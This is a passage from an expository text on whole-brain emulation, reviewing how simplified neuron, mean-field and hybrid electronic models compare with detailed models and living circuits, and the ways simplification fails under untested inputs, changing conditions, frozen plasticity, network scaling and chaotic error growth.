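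For someone building an emulation, getting the data for complex neuron models is now a bigger problem than the computation needed to run them. By the same rough count as before, the 8,104-parameter ELM neuron takes about 16,000 operations per millisecond, hundreds of times more than an integrate-and-fire neuron but far fewer than the detailed model. A point neuron requires a strength for each synapse. The branch version of the ELM neuron also requires data on which synapses share a branch, which a connectome can supply. But it has to be trained on a good detailed model of that type of cell, and a connectome isn't enough to provide one.

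## Simplified models of circuits and brain regions

Errors in one neuron model can spread to others in a circuit, so researchers have compared whole networks of detailed neuron models with networks of simple ones. They have also replaced populations of neurons with a few equations for their average activity, and connected electronic substitutes to living nervous systems.

### The same visual cortex with detailed and simple neurons

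In *Systematic integration of experimental data in biologically realistic models* (2019), Billeh, Cai and colleagues at the Allen Institute in Seattle modelled the mouse's primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes) at two levels of detail. One version uses multicompartment neurons with branches reconstructed from real cells. The other uses generalised leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which are point neurons with more flexible rules for threshold and reset. The group fitted both kinds of neuron to the same recordings.

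Each version has about 230,000 neurons, but in the detailed version only the core of the network consists of biophysically detailed cells. *Building and simulating a biophysically detailed network model* (Billeh, Gratiy and colleagues, 2018) reports about 51,000 of these cells, drawn from more than 100 models of individual neurons. Simple integrate-and-fire cells surround the core so that cells near its edge still have neighbours on every side.

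*Towards multipurpose bio-realistic models of cortical circuits* (Arkhipov, Billeh and colleagues, 2020) lists the many sources of data used in the rest of the construction. The data include the types of neuron in V1 and how common each is, the probability that one type connects to another, the strengths and delays of the connections, and the part of the dendrite that each kind of synapse targets. Recordings from live mice were used to model the input from the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes.

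The group published its full account in *Neuron* in 2020. With identical wiring, the two versions gave similar distributions of firing rates for the questions the group investigated. This is much weaker agreement than an input-output match, because two networks can have the same distribution of firing rates even if different cells fire, or the same cells fire at different times. On some measures the two versions can't be compared, because the point-neuron version doesn't produce the signal. For example, an electrode outside a cell picks up a voltage because current enters the cell in one place and leaves it in another, but a point neuron has no separate locations for current to enter and leave.

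The group also adjusted connection strengths to make the networks' activity resemble recordings, so some of the agreement between the two versions comes from tuning both towards the same target. The comparison shows that a point-neuron network can produce realistic firing rates after tuning, but not that point neurons could replace the neurons in a finished network without other changes.

The simpler version is enough for many purposes. *Modeling circuit mechanisms of opposing cortical responses to visual flow perturbations* (2024) used the point-neuron model, with 230,924 cells, to study how different layers of V1 respond to changes in visual motion. The model was attractive partly because it gives direct access to the synaptic currents arriving at every neuron, which experimenters can't measure in a living cortex.

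### Detailed neurons in a model that performs tasks

A model of V1 produces no behaviour, so it can't show whether simplification would change an animal's behaviour. Spaun, a brain model from the University of Waterloo in Canada, performs tasks using 2.5 million leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in about 20 brain areas, with about 8 billion connections. It receives images of digits through a simulated eye and writes its answers with a simulated arm. The same network can copy a digit, count, recall a list and complete a pattern, among other tasks, without being modified between them.

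Henry Markram, whose project had simulated about 31,000 neurons in far greater detail, said of Spaun, "It's not a brain model". Eliasmith, Gosmann and Choo (2016) responded in *BioSpaun* by putting detailed neurons into two of Spaun's areas. This replaces simple models with detailed ones, the reverse of the usual practice, but it also tests whether the behaviour depends on the choice of neuron model.

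The swap was possible because the group's way of building networks lets the designers calculate new connection strengths for a new kind of neuron. Each population of neurons in Spaun represents one or more numbers, which one can estimate from a weighted sum of the neurons' recent spikes. The designers choose what each population should compute, and an optimisation method finds connection strengths that compute it, taking account of how the neurons respond.

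The detailed neuron was a pyramidal cell with 20 compartments and nine types of ion channel, simplified from a model with several hundred compartments. Eliasmith and colleagues spread the excitatory synapses along its main dendrite and made the distant ones up to twice as strong, to compensate for signals fading on the way to the cell body.

The detailed cells were first tested in a small circuit that only passed on a signal. With 50 output neurons, their typical error was 0.21, compared with 0.1 for integrate-and-fire cells. BioSpaun then used detailed cells in place of the neurons in Spaun's inferotemporal cortex, the last stage of its visual system. It still classified 94 percent of handwritten digits correctly, as Spaun had done. Replacing the neurons in part of the frontal cortex that keeps track of the current task also made no observable difference to performance. So the extra noise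 in the small circuit didn't carry over to behaviour. One likely reason is that many slightly different patterns of activity lead to the same written digit.

Because BioSpaun includes ion channels, Eliasmith and colleagues could use it to simulate the effect of tetrodotoxin (TTX), the poison in pufferfish, which blocks sodium channels. They could switch off any fraction of these channels, which isn't possible with integrate-and-fire neurons because they have none.

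Blocking half the channels in the visual area had little effect on digit recognition. Blocking 72 percent reduced accuracy to 10 percent, the level expected from guessing. The frontal area was far more sensitive. When about 20 percent of the channels there were blocked, BioSpaun often began counting but stopped without giving an answer. When asked to reproduce a list of digits, it began writing but broke off, and it did no better than chance after the first two items. Eliasmith and colleagues attribute both failures to the network losing its record of the task before finishing it.

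This may be because signals pass through the visual area mostly in one direction, while the frontal area has to feed its output back into itself to maintain its memory, so errors can build up on every cycle. If so, a simplified module in a feedback loop needs to be more accurate than one that signals pass through once. The drug results are only predictions, as Eliasmith and colleagues didn't compare them with data from animals given TTX.

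BioSpaun is good evidence that a network can still perform a task after the neuron model in part of it is changed. It is weaker evidence about brain emulation, because the designers recalculated the connection strengths for the new cells. If simplifying neurons in an emulation means recalculating the strengths found in a particular brain, the emulation may still perform the task but lose what that brain had learned.

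### Replacing a population with its average activity

A mean-field model represents a population of neurons by a few averages, without simulating individual ones. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) reviews these models and describes one way to derive them.

Take N neurons of the same type and divide time into bins of length T. If K of them fire in a bin, the population's activity is m = K/(NT), in spikes per neuron per second. Suppose each neuron fires in the next bin with probability T × F(m), independently of the others. The function F, called the transfer function, gives the rate at which a typical neuron fires when the population's activity is m. The expected activity in the next bin is then F(m), so the expected change over one bin is F(m) − m. Dividing by T, treating time as continuous and writing ν for the mean activity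 gives

T dν/dt = F(ν) − ν

Activity therefore moves towards the rate at which the neurons' present input would make them fire.

Hugh Wilson and Jack Cowan published equations of this kind in 1972 for a population of excitatory neurons with activity E and a population of inhibitory neurons with activity I. In a common simplified form they are

τE dE/dt = −E + S(wEE E − wEI I + P)

τI dI/dt = −I + S(wIE E − wII I + Q)

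Each w is the strength of connections within or between populations, P and Q are external inputs, and τE and τI set how quickly each population responds. S is a curve that is nearly flat for weak input, then rises steeply and levels off. Wilson and Cowan chose the curve for its general shape and didn't derive it from a particular kind of neuron, so its parameters correspond only indirectly to properties of cells.

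These equations can produce rhythms, waves and memory. For example, suppose an excitatory population acts only on itself, with its activity E measured as a fraction of its maximum, S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and total input 8E − 4. Its activity can then settle at about 2 percent or about 98 percent of the maximum and stay there, so this single equation can store one bit.

### What has to be true for the average to work

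The derivation assumes that activity in the next time bin depends only on the present activity. It also assumes that neurons respond quickly enough to keep up with changes in their input, that they fire independently given the present activity, that none fires twice in the same bin, and that all neurons in a population behave alike. According to Bossard and colleagues, these assumptions hold best when neurons fire irregularly and with little synchrony. They are least reliable when many neurons fire together, when input changes quickly, or when the network is close to switching from one kind of activity to another.

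T can be hard to choose. In one model that the review describes, bins of 50 milliseconds best reproduced how long bursts of network activity lasted. But inhibitory neurons can fire 20 or more times a second during those bursts. With 50-millisecond bins, the firing probability T × F reaches 1 at 20 spikes a second and exceeds 1 at any higher rate, which is impossible for a probability.

The equation also gives only the average activity, while a finite population fluctuates around it. If neurons fire independently, the variance of the activity in one bin is F(1/T − F)/N. With 10,000 neurons, a rate of 10 spikes a second and bins of 5 milliseconds, the standard deviation is about 0.4 spikes a second. With 100 neurons it is about 4.4, nearly half the rate. Connections within the population can amplify these fluctuations.

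More elaborate versions therefore add equations for the fluctuations. Bossard and colleagues found an error in the standard equations, which later models had reused. Let A be the variance above and J the change in the next bin's activity per unit change in the current bin's. The old equations give a steady variance of A/(2(1 − J)), and the corrected equations give A/(1 − J²). For strong inhibitory feedback with J = −0.9, the corrected variance is 20 times as large as the old one. The equation for the mean keeps its form, and the error doesn't affect models that ignore fluctuations. Bossard and colleagues checked the correction against exact solutions of the underlying probability equation, but nobody has tested whether it improves agreement with networks of spiking neurons.

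### How well averages match spiking networks

Work on the review's main group of models includes a direct test against a network of 10,000 spiking neurons, four fifths of them excitatory. To get a transfer function, modellers calculated how a typical neuron's voltage would fluctuate under a given input, then fitted a formula for how often those fluctuations would cause a spike. In earlier work with simulated integrate-and-fire cells, a formula with a fixed threshold had a goodness of fit of about 85 percent. Letting the threshold depend on the fluctuations raised this to 99 percent.

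With transfer functions of this type, the mean-field model reproduced the distribution of spontaneous activity in the spiking network, though it slightly overestimated the mean firing rates. It did not reproduce the network's tendency to resonate at about 50 cycles a second, or the long quiet period after a strong stimulus, which occurs because the excitatory neurons adapt after intense activity. The transfer function included adaptation only at its steady level, so the model did not track recent activity.

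Later modellers added one variable, the average adaptation current, which changes slowly according to its own equation. The new model reproduced the quiet period, which lasts hundreds of milliseconds. Point neuron models use the same kind of extra variable to let a neuron's firing slow down under a steady current, but here one variable represents the average across thousands of neurons.

A simplified model can match a spiking network under some conditions but not others. Deschle and colleagues, cited by Bossard and colleagues, compared neural-mass models, which treat a patch of tissue as one unit with average activity, with the averaged activity of noisy integrate-and-fire networks. They varied the balance of excitatory and inhibitory neurons and the number of connections. The two kinds of model agreed only in particular regimes, notably near the point where slow synchronised rhythms begin.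 Elsewhere they differed in the size or frequency of the rhythms, or in how synchronised the neurons were. A good match at rest is therefore weak evidence that a model will also match during a seizure, in deep sleep or under an unusual drug.

Some reductions are exact, but only for special networks. The Montbrió-Pazó-Roxin equations reduce a population to two variables, its mean firing rate and mean voltage. They require infinitely many neurons of one mathematical type (quadratic integrate-and-fire), each connected to all the others, with a particular spread of excitability. No brain tissue meets these conditions, but the equations are useful for checking other methods.

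Modellers can also fit a surrogate to a population of neurons. Breyton and colleagues trained a neural network to predict moment-to-moment changes in a spiking network's mean firing rate and voltage. The surrogate reproduced a chaotic kind of activity that was absent from its training data. Bossard and colleagues call this encouraging but point out that such learned models can fail in conditions not covered by their training data.

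### Whole brains made of averages

The largest models of this type use one mean-field unit for each brain region. The review's main example, by Sacha and colleagues, covers 68 regions of the human cortex. Brain scans supply the strengths of the connections between regions and the lengths of the fibres, and these lengths determine the signal delays. Each region has three variables: the excitatory firing rate, the inhibitory firing rate and the adaptation current.

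Running such a model takes very little computation compared with simulating the neurons. Bossard and colleagues cite a spiking model of one human hemisphere that needs roughly 200 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core) to simulate ten seconds of activity. Modellers usually leave out fluctuations to limit the computation. A model with two populations in each of 68 regions has 136 firing rates, but a table of how every pair fluctuates together has 136², or 18,496, entries.

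Sacha and colleagues used their model to simulate the effects of drugs. For the anaesthetic propofol, they lengthened the decay of inhibitory signals from 5 to 7 milliseconds. For drugs such as ketamine, they shortened the decay of excitatory signals from 5 to 3.75 milliseconds. In both cases they also increased adaptation sixfold, so the results don't isolate the effect of the synaptic change. Simulated propofol, but not simulated ketamine, made patterns of activity across the brain follow the anatomical connections more closely. Brain scans of people given the two drugs show the same difference, though it was larger in the model.

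A model with no individual neurons can still represent some drugs, if the drug's effect corresponds to a parameter that was kept after averaging. But every region in this model has identical internal properties, and differences between regions come only from their connections. The model reproduces broad features of wakefulness, sleep and anaesthesia, but it contains nothing that could distinguish one person's memories from another's.

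### An electronic neuron in a lobster

A living animal is a harder test for a module than a comparison of two simulations, because the module has to work with real cells. The first such replacements used the pyloric circuit of lobsters, a group of about 14 neurons that drives the muscles moving food out of the stomach. Biologists already knew how these neurons connect.

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, recorded the voltages of neurons that they had isolated from the rest of the circuit. Although each cell contains many kinds of channel, three to five variables were enough to account for its electrical activity. They used a model developed by Hindmarsh and Rose:

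dx/dt = ay + bx² − cx³ − dz + I

dy/dt = e − fx² − y

dz/dt = μ(−z + S(x + h))

Here x is the membrane voltage, y represents fast currents and z slow ones. I is a steady input current, and the remaining letters are constants. Because μ is very small, z changes slowly, and its rise and fall switch the cell between silence and bursts of spikes. The group built an analogue circuit that implements the equations, whose parts cost $7.50 according to the university's announcement, UCSD (1999).

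The circuit exchanged current with a living cell through electrodes. One electrode measured the cell's voltage, and another injected a current proportional to the difference between that voltage and the electronic neuron's. The electronic neuron received an equal and opposite current. This exchange imitates the gap junctions that connect many of these neurons.

Szucs, Varona and colleagues (2000) published the experiment in *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*. Abarbanel and Selverston (2000) write in *Physics and Medicine* that after the experimenters disabled a key cell, the biological neurons oscillated in an irregular pattern that muscles couldn't have used. Connecting the electronic neuron restored the normal rhythm.

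The replacement was smaller than suggested by UCSD's early publicity, which described an electronic neuron joining a group of 14 biological ones. Pinto, Varona and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the original one, report in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons* that it replaced the circuit's AB neuron in its interaction with an isolated pair of PD neurons. AB bursts spontaneously and is electrically coupled to the two PD neurons, so the three together act as the circuit's pacemaker.

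Pinto and colleagues added a fourth, even slower variable to represent processes such as the release of calcium stored in the cell. They coupled two of these electronic neurons and varied the strength and sign of the connection. The two fired in bursts together when the coupling was positive and alternately when it was negative, as pairs of living neurons had in an earlier experiment. They also connected one electronic neuron to a living PD neuron, with the AB neuron still in place, and saw the same pattern.

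The experimenters had greatly simplified the conditions. They adjusted the shape of the electronic neuron's output to resemble the output of each cell it would join. In the test with the living PD neuron, they also cut the nerve that brings activating signals from other ganglia and used a drug to block chemical synapses from the rest of the circuit, which left electrical current as the only signal between the electronic and living cells. A replacement in an intact animal would also have to release chemicals and respond to those that other cells release.

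Pinto and colleagues describe earlier work by Le Masson and colleagues, who used a more detailed replacement, a computer model with three compartments and eight types of ion channel that ran in real time. At different times it replaced the circuit's LP neuron, a PD neuron or a PY neuron, and it reproduced many aspects of the normal rhythm. Much of this detail may be unnecessary for restoring a rhythm, since the three-variable model also did so, though the two groups replaced different cells under different conditions.

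The surrounding tissue can also change in response to a new part. In *Coupling a model neuron to a rhythmic biological circuit*, Prinz and Marder slowed the rhythm of the lobster's circuit by adding a simulated neuron. Over several hours, the living neurons sped up again. This kind of adjustment could make an imperfect replacement look better than it is. It could also push the circuit away from its original state even if the replacement worked well for the first few minutes, so a short test isn't enough.

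Scaling this up is difficult because each living cell needs its own electrodes. *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering* (2016) notes that electrodes inside cells limited such hybrids to one or a few biological neurons. Experiments on larger pieces of tissue give up access to individual cells. In *Real-time interaction between a neuromorphic electronic circuit and the spinal cord*, Jung, Brauer and Abbas connected a chip that imitates the spinal circuits for movement to the isolated spinal cord of a lamprey, an eel-like fish. With signals passing in both directions, the combined system produced stable rhythms. However, the chip interacted with a working spinal cord rather than replacing a missing part of it.

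### A prosthesis for the hippocampus

Theodore Berger, Robert Hampson and colleagues have tried to imitate the signals of the hippocampus, a much more complicated structure that is essential for forming new memories of events. Neurons in one of its areas, CA3, send signals to neurons in another, CA1. The researchers recorded from both areas and fitted a model that uses recent spikes in CA3 to predict when CA1 neurons will spike.

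For one input x and one output neuron, the model adds up

w(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(τ) x(t − τ) + Σ k₂(τ₁, τ₂) x(t − τ₁) x(t − τ₂) + feedback + noise

and predicts a spike whenever w crosses a threshold. The function k₁ gives the effect of a single spike that arrived τ ago. The function k₂ gives the additional effect of a pair of spikes, so that two close together can count for more or less than their sum. The feedback term represents the lasting effects of the neuron's own recent spikes. With many inputs, each has its own functions. The result is a surrogate, fitted entirely to recorded spikes.

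In 2011 Berger's team reported tests in which a rat pressed one of two levers, waited, and then had to press the other to get a reward. The model used CA3 activity to predict the pattern of CA1 firing that went with successfully remembering the first lever, and electrodes delivered a corresponding pattern of pulses to CA1. The stimulation restored much of the rats' performance after a drug that blocks synaptic transmission had disrupted activity in the hippocampus. It also improved the performance of rats that had not received the drug.

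Hampson's team reported the first human version in 2018. The participants had epilepsy and already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. They looked at a picture and, after a delay, picked it out from several others. The researchers fitted a model to each person's own recordings and used it to stimulate CA1 while the person first viewed the picture. Participants did better on trials with this stimulation and recognised more of the pictures in a later test. In a follow-up the group published in 2024, the stimulation was a fixed pattern for each category of picture and didn't depend on CA3 activity at the time. Memory improved in some cases and got worse in others.

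The device comes closer than the lobster experiments to something an emulation would need, because its model covers many inputs and outputs and it affects behaviour. But it did not replace CA3 or CA1. The electrodes recorded a tiny sample of the neurons in each area, and every pulse affected many cells near an electrode, so the device didn't deliver the predicted spikes to individual CA1 neurons. Living CA1 cells still had to turn the stimulation into signals for the rest of the brain.

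An exact replacement would also have left the undrugged rats' memory performance unchanged, because it would only have reproduced what their healthy tissue was about to do anyway. Their improvement suggests that the stimulation strengthened patterns associated with success. That is useful in a treatment, but it would make an emulation behave differently from the original brain.

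## What a simplified model leaves out

Researchers have mostly fitted and tested replacement modules on a limited range of inputs, under one set of conditions, over minutes or hours. An emulation of a person would have to run for years in circumstances the tests did not cover, where a simplified module can go wrong for several reasons, some much easier to fix than others.

### Inputs that nobody tested

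If time is divided into one-millisecond steps and each synapse either receives a spike or doesn't at each step, a neuron with 1,000 synapses has 20,000 yes-or-no inputs over 20 milliseconds. These allow 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, a number with 6,021 digits. A thousand computers, each simulating the neuron a thousand times faster than real time, would simulate about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ patterns in a thousand years.

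Most of these patterns would never occur in a brain, because a typical pattern has half the synapses active at every step. If each synapse receives one spike a second on average, 20 milliseconds of input contain about 20 spikes. But those spikes can still be distributed over the 20,000 places in about 4 × 10⁶⁷ ways, so a model can be fitted to almost none of the inputs it may have to handle. For the rest, it relies on generalisation, the assumption that untested patterns have effects like those of the tested ones.

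If a neuron with 1,000 synapses simply added up its inputs, measuring its response to each synapse would be enough to predict its response to any pattern. If pairs of synapses also interact, there are 499,500 pairs to measure, which a simulation can manage. But there are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten synapses, which is too many to measure, so the modeller has to assume, often reasonably, that nearly all of them have no effect beyond that of the smaller groups within them.

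Dendrites make that assumption risky. Suppose the neuron has 50 branches with 20 synapses each, and a branch produces a large extra response only if at least ten of its synapses receive spikes within the same 20 milliseconds. With independent random input at one spike a second per synapse, this happens somewhere in the neuron about once in nine years. In a living brain it could happen every few seconds, if the cells that connect to one branch tend to fire together. Raising the random input to ten spikes a second increases the rate to about three times a second, but all the other branches then receive heavy input too, so the surrogate still gets no examples of one active branch in an otherwise quiet cell.

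Shaul Druckmann, a neurobiologist at Stanford University, raised this problem in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Shaul Druckmann, September 5, 2019* (2019). He said there was evidence that inputs do cluster in living brains. Experimenters can't easily check how a neuron responds to clustered inputs. They can't stimulate all of its input cells in different combinations, and even recording from one dendrite and the cell body together takes exceptional skill. Druckmann also described a competition for neuron models whose organisers assumed that inputs are randomly distributed and that dendrites simply add them up. They injected the resulting current into the cell body, so entrants had to model only what happens after the dendrites have combined the inputs.

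The detailed models often used to train surrogates also leave things out. Druckmann's main example was calcium, which moves inside a real neuron and affects some of its ion channels. Most detailed models greatly simplify this. He still expected that working models of human intelligence would need little biophysical detail, because simple artificial neurons can produce the same kinds of nonlinear response more efficiently. His prediction was about performing tasks as well as people do, but an emulation must also reproduce the responses of one particular brain.

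### Circuits that match until conditions change

The lobster's pyloric circuit, in which electronic neurons have replaced living ones, is also useful for studying how different mechanisms produce the same activity. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the circuit with three cells connected by seven synapses: one cell for the pacemaker group (AB and the two PD neurons), one for LP and one for all the PY neurons. They tried every combination of five or six versions of each cell and five or six strengths for each synapse, starting at zero, which took 20,250,000 simulations.

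In a normal rhythm, the PD, LP and PY neurons fire bursts in that order, and about 4 million of the simulated networks did this. Prinz and colleagues compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 networks (2.2 percent of all those simulated), all 15 features fell within the normal range. These networks included every combination of cells. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum, but the one from LP to PY had to be weak.

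The simulations show which circuits would work, but they are not evidence that real lobsters vary so much. *Models wagging the dog* (Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues) questions both that conclusion and the use of a database of models to reach it. Later measurements support a more modest version of the conclusion. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports two- to sixfold variation in many of the properties that matter to the circuit's activity. Biologists call it degeneracy when different mechanisms do the same job, and the review *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity* describes it in the mammalian hippocampus too.

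Because of degeneracy, a circuit model with some wrong values may still produce the right rhythm, though this depends partly on which values are wrong. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* used the same kind of three-cell model and found that the rhythm tolerated changes in the synapses better than changes in the cells' own ion channels. If this is generally true, it is unfortunate for emulation, because a connectome contains much more information about synapses than about channels.

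Degeneracy becomes a problem when conditions change. Warming speeds up the processes in a neuron, but by different amounts. A process's Q10 is the factor by which it increases when the temperature rises by 10 °C. Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010), in *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, measured several Q10s in the crab *Cancer borealis*, which has a similar pyloric circuit. For one potassium current, the conductance had a Q10 of 1.9 and the rate at which the current switched off had a Q10 of 3.8. Warming from 7 to 23 °C therefore multiplies the conductance by about 2.8 and the switching-off rate by about 8.5. Over this range, the rhythm sped up about fourfold, but every neuron kept its place in the cycle.

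To find out whether bursting neurons do this automatically, Tang and colleagues also simulated 1,270 versions of a pacemaker cell, all of which fired in bursts at 23.5 °C. Only 60.5 percent kept bursting at all temperatures between 7 and 23.5 °C and sped up steadily as they warmed. Others slowed down as they warmed or switched between bursts and single spikes. A modeller who checked only for bursting at 23.5 °C would have accepted all 1,270 versions.

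Living circuits also behave differently from one another at higher temperatures. Tang, Taylor and colleagues (*Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*, 2012) removed the ganglia (clusters of neurons) that contain the circuit from crabs and heated the ganglia in steps to 31 °C. Circuits from different crabs behaved alike up to 23 °C. Above that, their timing varied more between animals and the rhythms generally deteriorated, each beyond its own critical temperature. Some stopped, while a few remained normal even at 31 °C. Cooling the ganglia restored the rhythm.

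Acidity has similar effects. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, found that the rhythm generally held between pH 6.1 and 8.8. At pH 5.5 some circuits kept a normal rhythm and others fell silent. Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, changed temperature and pH together and found that circuits in very acidic or very alkaline fluid failed at lower temperatures than the others. At moderate temperatures all the circuits had looked almost the same, so a test in acid would have missed the difference unless it also included heat.

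Different currents may serve the same function at different temperatures. According to *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, blocking a current can therefore have quite different effects in a warm circuit and a cold one. If a modeller merges two currents because they seem interchangeable at room temperature, the simplified neuron can't reproduce these differences.

Fever, low blood sugar and many drugs change the balance between currents in neurons, and people differ in how they respond. A simplified model fitted to one person's brain in ordinary waking life may contain no information about that person's response to an anaesthetic. The modeller can add the dose as another input, but then needs either recordings of that person under the drug or a model that includes the mechanism the drug acts on.

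### Parts that stop changing

Most surrogates are fixed once their makers have fitted them. A real module also has slowly changing properties θ, such as the strengths of its synapses and the number of each kind of channel:

output = f(recent input, θ)

dθ/dt = h(activity, surrounding chemicals, θ)

Freezing the surrogate means setting h to zero. This makes almost no difference in a short test, but the small changes it omits accumulate. A synapse that strengthens by 0.1 percent an hour doubles in strength in about a month.

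Learning is the most obvious loss. If all its synapses were frozen, an emulation could probably keep a telephone number in mind through continuing activity, but it couldn't store the number for next week. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest changing a surrogate's input weights, but this solves only part of the problem, because the modeller also needs the rule that governs the changes. At many synapses, learning depends on the voltage and calcium concentration nearby. A surrogate that predicts only the cell's spikes doesn't calculate either, so it would need extra outputs for them.

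Neuromodulators can change a circuit much faster. In the crab, many of them come from neurons in other ganglia. Haddad and Marder (2018), in *Circuit robustness to temperature perturbation is altered by neuromodulators*, removed this input and found that the pyloric rhythm became less stable as the temperature changed. Adding proctolin, a signalling molecule found in crabs, made the rhythm more robust, while serotonin made it less robust. The circuit's heat tolerance therefore depends on the chemicals around it as well as on its own cells.

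Research on the crab's slower chewing rhythm shows how holding modulatory input constant could mislead a modeller. *Neuromodulation to the Rescue* (Städele, Heigele and Stein, 2015) found that modest warming can stop the rhythm in an isolated circuit, because more current leaks out of its neurons, and that modulatory input can restore it. In *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits*, Städele and Stein (2022) heated the ganglia separately. Warming only the ganglion that generates the rhythm stopped the rhythm. When they also warmed the upstream ganglia to the same temperature, a modulatory neuron there became more active and the rhythm returned. A modeller who fitted a surrogate with constant modulatory input would conclude that the circuit fails when warm, but in the animal the ganglia warm together and the rhythm continues.

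Living circuits can also repair themselves. In *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness after prolonged removal*, More-Potdar and Golowasch cut off the pyloric circuit's modulatory input. After about 24 hours, the circuit's activity and its tolerance of temperature changes were close to normal again. A surrogate fitted just after the cut would stay impaired unless it included some version of the process by which the neurons adjust themselves.

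Hormones and growth act over even longer periods. A modeller can treat hormone levels as constant when simulating a few minutes of thought, but not when simulating puberty. A growing brain also gains and loses synapses.

A simulated drug can act only on something the model contains, such as BioSpaun's sodium channels. Bossard and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge a simplified model partly by which interventions it can still represent. They also warn that reproducing brain-wide activity doesn't identify a unique molecular cause. A model can get one drug's effect right by changing the wrong parameter, and then fail when somebody adds a second drug.

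Properties that the simplified model holds fixed are the easiest omission to fix in principle, because modellers can add slow variables and rules for changing them. Getting the data is harder, because learning and recovery take place over days or years, while a few minutes of recording may be enough to fit a module's fast responses.

### Fluctuations in a smaller network

Another way to simplify a network is to use fewer neurons of the same kind, or fewer synapses. Modellers usually try to compensate by making the remaining synapses stronger. *Scalability of asynchronous networks is limited by one-to-one mapping between effective connectivity* (van Albada, Helias and Diesmann, 2014) showed that this has a limit if the smaller network must keep both the average activity and the correlations, which measure how much neurons tend to fire together.

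Suppose each neuron receives K synapses of strength J from other neurons in the network, whose average activity is ν (suitably scaled). It also receives input from outside. For a single population,

mean input = JKν + mean external input

variance of input = J²Kν + external variance

The variance contains J² because the variances of independent inputs add up, and each is proportional to the square of its strength.

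Correlations depend on feedback, since a chance increase in activity comes back to the network as extra excitation or inhibition. The amount of feedback is roughly

W = SJK

where S is the change in a neuron's activity per unit of extra input. In the simplest network that van Albada and colleagues analyse, part of the correlation between two neurons fades with time constant τ/(1 − W), where τ is the time constant of a single neuron. With τ = 10 ms and inhibitory feedback of W = −4, this is 2 ms. They prove that, apart from special cases, only one value of W is consistent with a given pattern of correlations over time. Keeping the correlations therefore means keeping W. S stays the same if the mean and variance of the input do, so JK must stay the same too.

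Now remove half the synapses. Keeping JK constant requires doubling J, which preserves the mean input. But J²K also doubles, so the network now generates twice as much variance as before. The modeller can compensate by making the external input steadier, but its variance can't fall below zero. The smallest fraction of synapses that can remain is therefore

internal variance ÷ (internal variance + external variance)

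If 73 percent of the input variance comes from inside the network, the modeller can remove at most 27 percent of the synapses, because removing that many raises the internal variance to the original total variance. One of the networks in the paper has this limit. A more realistic model of a patch of cortex can lose only about 10 percent.

Multiplying J by the square root of 2 instead would keep the internal variance constant, but W would weaken from −4 to about −2.8 and the time constant would rise from 2 ms to 2.6 ms. Larger changes in feedback can change the kind of activity the network produces. When the researchers used the square-root rule to enlarge a network from 10,000 to 50,000 inhibitory neurons, it began to oscillate strongly.

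Removing neurons while keeping W the same increases correlations in inverse proportion to the number of neurons left, so halving the network doubles them. This affects learning because some synapses change according to whether the cells they connect fire at nearly the same time. Slowing the learning rule by the same factor can partly compensate, but changes in the timing of correlations are harder to correct.

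The limit looks especially severe for a scaled-down whole brain. The Fudan simulation of 86 billion neurons kept only a tenth to a fifth of the usual number of synapses. A whole brain also gets little outside input except through the senses, so nearly all the variance is internal and the formula allows almost no reduction.

However, the result covers only networks with irregular, weakly synchronised firing, in which modellers adjust only synaptic strengths, firing thresholds and external input. Van Albada and colleagues don't claim that every model has a minimum size, and they recommend checking a reduced network's results against those of a network near its natural size. A mean-field model can avoid the limit if it includes equations for fluctuations. Many whole-brain models leave these equations out, which can change their behaviour. For instance, if a model tracks only average activity,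 a population with two stable levels of activity stays at the same level forever, whereas random fluctuations may sometimes switch a small group of real neurons to the other level.

### Errors that grow

Even a model without these faults would eventually produce different spikes from the original. In a chaotic system, a small difference d grows roughly as

d × e^(kt)

until it is no longer small. The correct k for a human brain is uncertain, but k = 10 per second shows how quickly this can happen. An error of one in a million reaches full size after ln(10⁶)/10, or about 1.4 seconds. Making the model a thousand times more accurate delays this by only 0.7 seconds. The rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic, about one part in 10¹⁶, would take 3.7 seconds. Two computers that ran the same emulation but added the numbers in a different order would soon disagree about individual spikes.

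The original brain couldn't reproduce its own spikes one for one either. If somebody could return it to almost exactly the same state and let it run again, a few ion channels opening at different moments would change the later spikes. Spike-for-spike agreement therefore can't be the standard for more than a short period. Bossard and colleagues say of brain models in general that, for many questions, matching each spike is neither possible nor the right test.

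A more sensible aim is to reproduce the range of things the original might do and how often it would do each. Someone asked the same question twice may phrase the answer differently, and so may an accurate emulation.

Some things about a brain can be predictable even if the timing of its spikes is chaotic. People remember their names for decades, for example. Some circuits correct small errors. The activity of the self-exciting population from the previous section settles at about 2 or 98 percent of its maximum, and with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, a small displacement from either level halves about every 8 milliseconds. The population can therefore store a bit even if the spikes that maintain it never repeat exactly. A simplified module has to keep such stable states at the right activity levels, which it can do without predicting individual spikes.

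### Does the brain's own noise excuse missing detail?

People who favour simpler models can reasonably answer many of these worries by pointing out that brains are noisy, so details whose effects are smaller than the noise may not matter. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* describes the activity of cortical neurons as similar to a Poisson process, in which the chance of a spike at one moment doesn't depend on earlier spikes. If a brain works well with such irregular signals, a replacement that shifts a few spikes should be harmless.

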